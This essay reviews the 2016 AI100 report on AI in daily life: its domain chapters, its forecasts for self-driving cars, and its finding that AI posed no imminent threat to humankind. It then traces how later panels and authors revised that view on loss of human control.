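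The table gives the main difficulty AI100 assigned to each domain in the report, along with one of the panel's expectations. The page counts come from the table of contents and are approximate because some chapters start partway down a page.

| Domain | Pages | Main difficulty | What the panel expected by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transportation | 6 | Making safe and reliable hardware | Self-driving vehicles become commonplace |
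| Home and service robots | 1 | Making safe and reliable hardware | Robots deliver packages and clean offices, but stay limited to narrow jobs |
| Healthcare | 6 | Working smoothly with human experts | Software helps to check medical images, but does not fully automate radiology |
| Education | 4 | Working smoothly with human experts | Schools use many more automated tutors, but keep their teachers |
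| Low-resource communities | 1 | Gaining public trust | Predictive models could help agencies direct aid, if funders support the work |
| Public safety and security | 2 | Gaining public trust | Cities rely heavily on AI for surveillance and policing |
| Employment and workplace | 2 | Overcoming fears that AI will marginalise people | AI replaces tasks more often than whole jobs in the near term |
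| Entertainment | 2 | Avoiding a loss of contact between people | Entertainment becomes more interactive and personal |

Transportation and healthcare take up about half of the 24 pages. Employment takes up two, although Stone singled out jobs and incomes as an urgent problem when the report came out. The panel did not explain why it divided the space this way. Part of the reason may be that in 2016 there were many more working systems to describe for cars and hospitals than for food banks.

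The members' own research probably mattered too. The chapter on low-resource communities includes a proposal from Milind Tambe's research group to spread advice about HIV through the social networks of homeless young people in Los Angeles. This domain is the hardest to justify by either version of the test, because the panel wrote that funders had neglected such work and that existing efforts were only beginning. It is still a good choice for a report meant to guide funders as well as to forecast. Finance has a stronger case under the original test, but the panel gave it no chapter and only mentioned credit scoring, fraud detection and high-speed trading in various places.

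The summary assigns one main difficulty to each domain or pair of domains, which makes it easy to remember but does not always match the chapters. In the education chapter, the panel blamed slow adoption mainly on a lack of money and of evidence that the technology helped students learn. In the healthcare chapter, it wrote at length about regulation, poor electronic records and the difficulty of sharing data between hospitals, problems that better cooperation between software and doctors would not solve.

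### Three levels and four audiences

The report has three levels. A reader can stop after the executive summary, continue to an overview of about five pages, or go on to the core, which contains the eight domain chapters and sections on research trends and public policy.

The report took this structure because it had four audiences. The committee wanted to give the general public an accurate and accessible picture of AI. It also hoped the report would help companies decide where to put resources, help governments plan, and help researchers and their funders set priorities.

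The panel gave its most specific advice to governments. It recommended that they acquire expertise in AI at every level, so that officials would not block useful systems out of ignorance or approve dangerous ones on a company's word. It also wanted them to remove obstacles to research on fairness, security, privacy and social effects. Under some readings of American computer-crime and copyright law, for example, an academic or journalist who took apart a company's AI system to examine it might be breaking the law. Third, the panel recommended more public and private funding for interdisciplinary research on AI's effects. It opposed regulating "AI" as a single category, because the risks differ so much between uses such as loan decisions and surgical robots.

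Researchers learned less from the report. Its section on research trends is about four pages long, with a paragraph or two on most subfields, and would have been more useful to a civil servant than to a specialist.

Most people who heard about the report would have learned of its top level. GeekWire's release-day story quoted only the report's executive summary, and it described the eight domains in terms that closely follow the draft press release Grosz and colleagues had circulated. A layered report is supposed to work this way, but it also means that a forecast stated too strongly near the front will reach more people than the careful version in the chapter.

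The chapter template, which looked 15 years back and 15 years forward, suited home robots well. The panel could start with the Trilobite, a robotic vacuum cleaner that Electrolux launched in 2001, and the Roomba, which followed a year later at a tenth of the price. By 2016 there were 16 million Roombas, but the many other household robots that people had expected had not arrived. The panel therefore made a modest forecast that research on robot arms might reach the home "perhaps around 2025".

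The panel had trouble saying how AI had affected employment so far, because a recession, globalisation and ordinary software had all changed the job market in the same years. It said that precise forecasts about entertainment were hard because people's tastes change.

Looking at 30 years as a whole, the panel member who wrote for the Computing Research Association was surprised by how few new and disruptive ideas appeared, and by how hard it was to know which existing ideas would combine to produce sudden progress. Research on autonomous driving had advanced steadily for three decades before several developments came together and surprised even the experts. A panel that extends existing trends will tend to miss the next such combination, even if it already knows all the ideas involved.

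### Transportation: the forecast and the outcome so far

The panel began the history in its transportation chapter with satellite navigation, which it dated to 2001 in private cars. It then listed the automated functions that followed: parking assistance in 2003, lane-departure systems in 2004, adaptive cruise control in 2005 and automated lane changing in 2015. In 2004, no team finished a driverless desert race organised by the US Defense Department's research agency. By the time of the report, Google's self-driving cars had driven more than 1.5 million miles.

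The panel distinguished Google's approach, in which the car needs no human input, from Tesla's, in which a person must be ready to take over. It doubted that Tesla's approach would last, because as drivers come to trust the car, they pay less attention to the road and become less reliable when they have to take over. The first fatal crash of a Tesla driving in this mode had just made the problem more pressing.

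Progress outside the car had been slower. Cities had installed cameras and sensors to time traffic lights and adjust tolls, but they had no common standards. Cost, privacy worries and the difficulty of coordinating many organisations slowed them down.

The panel wrote that autonomous transportation would "soon be commonplace" and that cars would come to drive better than people. It also expected driverless trucks and delivery vehicles. It gave few dates of its own, but it cited without criticism a prediction that people would widely adopt self-driving cars by 2020. It also predicted that most vehicles in 2030 would still look and work much like those of 2016, and that flying passenger drones would not be a common way to travel.

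The panel was less sure how all this would affect traffic. Shared driverless cars might reduce the number of miles driven, especially with well-designed tolls. But the total might also rise, because cars would make some trips empty and people might accept longer journeys if they could work or watch a film on the way. In the overview, however, the panel predicted that traffic jams and parking problems would become obsolete, which is a stronger claim than the chapter supports.

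By late 2026 driverless taxis were an established business in some American cities. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has found that its cars are involved in far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That supports the panel's forecast about safety, although Waymo was assessing its own cars. The forecast about adoption has been less accurate. Driverless taxis still account for a tiny share of the trips Americans take, and the prediction for 2020 was wrong.

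The panel may also have been wrong to call hardware the main difficulty. The chapter cited unexpected events as one reason experts had once thought city driving too complex to automate, and coping with those depends largely on software. Driverless services could still grow a great deal in the four years left before 2030.

### Leaving out the extremes

Grosz and Stone wrote that the panel deliberately gave little weight to views it considered too optimistic or too pessimistic. Such views were common in the press, and the panel wanted to offer a balanced assessment by people close to the technology.

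There is a good case for this choice, because the panel had limited space and another discussion of killer robots would have been little use to a reader who wanted to know about driverless taxis or medical software. Researchers also know about limits of their systems that newspaper columnists are often unaware of.

But whether a view is too pessimistic depends on how dangerous AI is, so the policy assumes an answer to the question that most needed an argument. The panel relied on its own judgement, without setting out the views it rejected or naming anyone who held them. In the overview, it dismissed the frightening portrayals of AI in films and novels, which are easy to reject. GeekWire had to add the names of Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk to tell its readers who was worried. The AAAI panel of 2008–2009 had also been sceptical, but it had at least given long-term concerns their own subgroup.

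The panel made a partial exception for jobs. It thought AI was highly unlikely to replace all human work within a generation, but took seriously the worry that many people might eventually be unable to earn an acceptable living from their labour. This passage is more informative than the treatment of long-term risk, because the panel explained what would have to happen and what governments could do about it.

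The panel also did not exclude optimism very strictly. Its predictions of self-driving cars for everyone by 2020 and an end to traffic jams were about as optimistic as anything in the newspapers.

### An "imminent threat to humankind"?

In the executive summary, the panel reported no cause for concern that AI was an "imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built a machine with self-sustaining long-term goals and intentions, and nobody was likely to do so in the near future. The panel thought that people might use AI to do harm, but that AI systems were unlikely to choose to do harm in the near term.

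Two broader beliefs supported this finding. The panel thought that AI systems were specialised and that each application needed years of research and careful construction. It also expected techniques to improve gradually, which would give society time to adapt, though it allowed that a small improvement could occasionally lead to a dramatic new application. If both beliefs were right, a dangerous general intelligence would very probably come only after a long warning.

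The panel went further in the overview, writing that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". It gave no argument for this, and the claim seems inconsistent with its account of intelligence. A few pages later, the panel said that a calculator and a human brain differ in scale, speed, autonomy and generality, but not in kind. If that is so, it is hard to see why machines could not eventually surpass the brain in all four.

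The panel also thought that public fear of AI was a risk. If a suspicious public slowed AI's development or drove it underground, the work of making it safe would suffer. That could happen, but the argument is about how people should react to a danger and doesn't help them judge how large the danger is.

In his framing memo, Horvitz had proposed research on how people might lose control of machines and how to prevent it. The first panel answered only the much narrower question of whether the danger was close. But the memo listed topics for a century of studies, and the committee had asked this panel about daily life over 15 years. The member who wrote for the Computing Research Association thought the study might later be forced to deal with more powerful AI. Still, loss of control was the one topic on which waiting for a later panel could be harmful, and the 2016 panel could have recommended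 research on it without predicting that it would happen.

Two years later Grosz and Stone were still confident about the first of the two supporting beliefs, writing that general-purpose AI remained science fiction. They explained that driving a car and folding laundry need very different algorithms, and that it is a mistake to assume a machine that can do one must be close to doing the other. General-purpose chatbots soon weakened that argument.

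When the second panel annotated the 2016 report, Littman, Ajunwa and Berger (2021) summarised the main differences in *Annotations on the 2016 Report*. They observed that the first panel had often balanced a possible harm against an abstract better future that careful deployment would bring. The first panel did use some version of this formula for predictive policing, discrimination against poor communities and parole decisions. By 2021, Littman and colleagues wrote, many of the harms were no longer hypothetical, and better technology alone would not fix them. Their summary covers bias, privacy, security, safety and military uses, but it does not mention the finding about an imminent threat.

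Stone's published position had changed by 2024. *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024), which he wrote with three others, sets out ten priorities for AI. The tenth is to study potential catastrophes, including an irrevocable loss of human control over AI systems. The paper calls for failsafe designs, simulations of possible threats, and laws to stop companies from deploying powerful systems that have not met standards of due diligence. It also calls for research into why AI abilities sometimes advance suddenly as models grow, whereas the 2016 panel had expected techniques to improve without unexpected jumps. None of this strictly contradicts the earlier finding, since a danger can deserve study without being imminent. But the 2016 panel had made no such recommendations, and had worried more about regulation that would hold AI back.

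The third panel revised the first report more directly. Stone had presented that report in 2016 as a realistic alternative to science fiction, and ten years later the third panel concluded that risks "once seen as pure science fiction are now emerging." In listing the main findings, Smith does not specify which risks the panel meant, but the finding on cybersecurity may indicate them. It covers people who abuse AI and, separately, the possibility that powerful AI systems might themselves cause harm in the real world.

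The 2016 finding that AI posed no "imminent" threat to humankind has held up to some extent, because AI did not threaten humankind's survival in the years immediately afterwards, but the reasons behind it have held up less well. AI systems became general much sooner than the panel expected, and their abilities sometimes improved in jumps, so later panels could not assume, as the first one had, that there would be a long warning.
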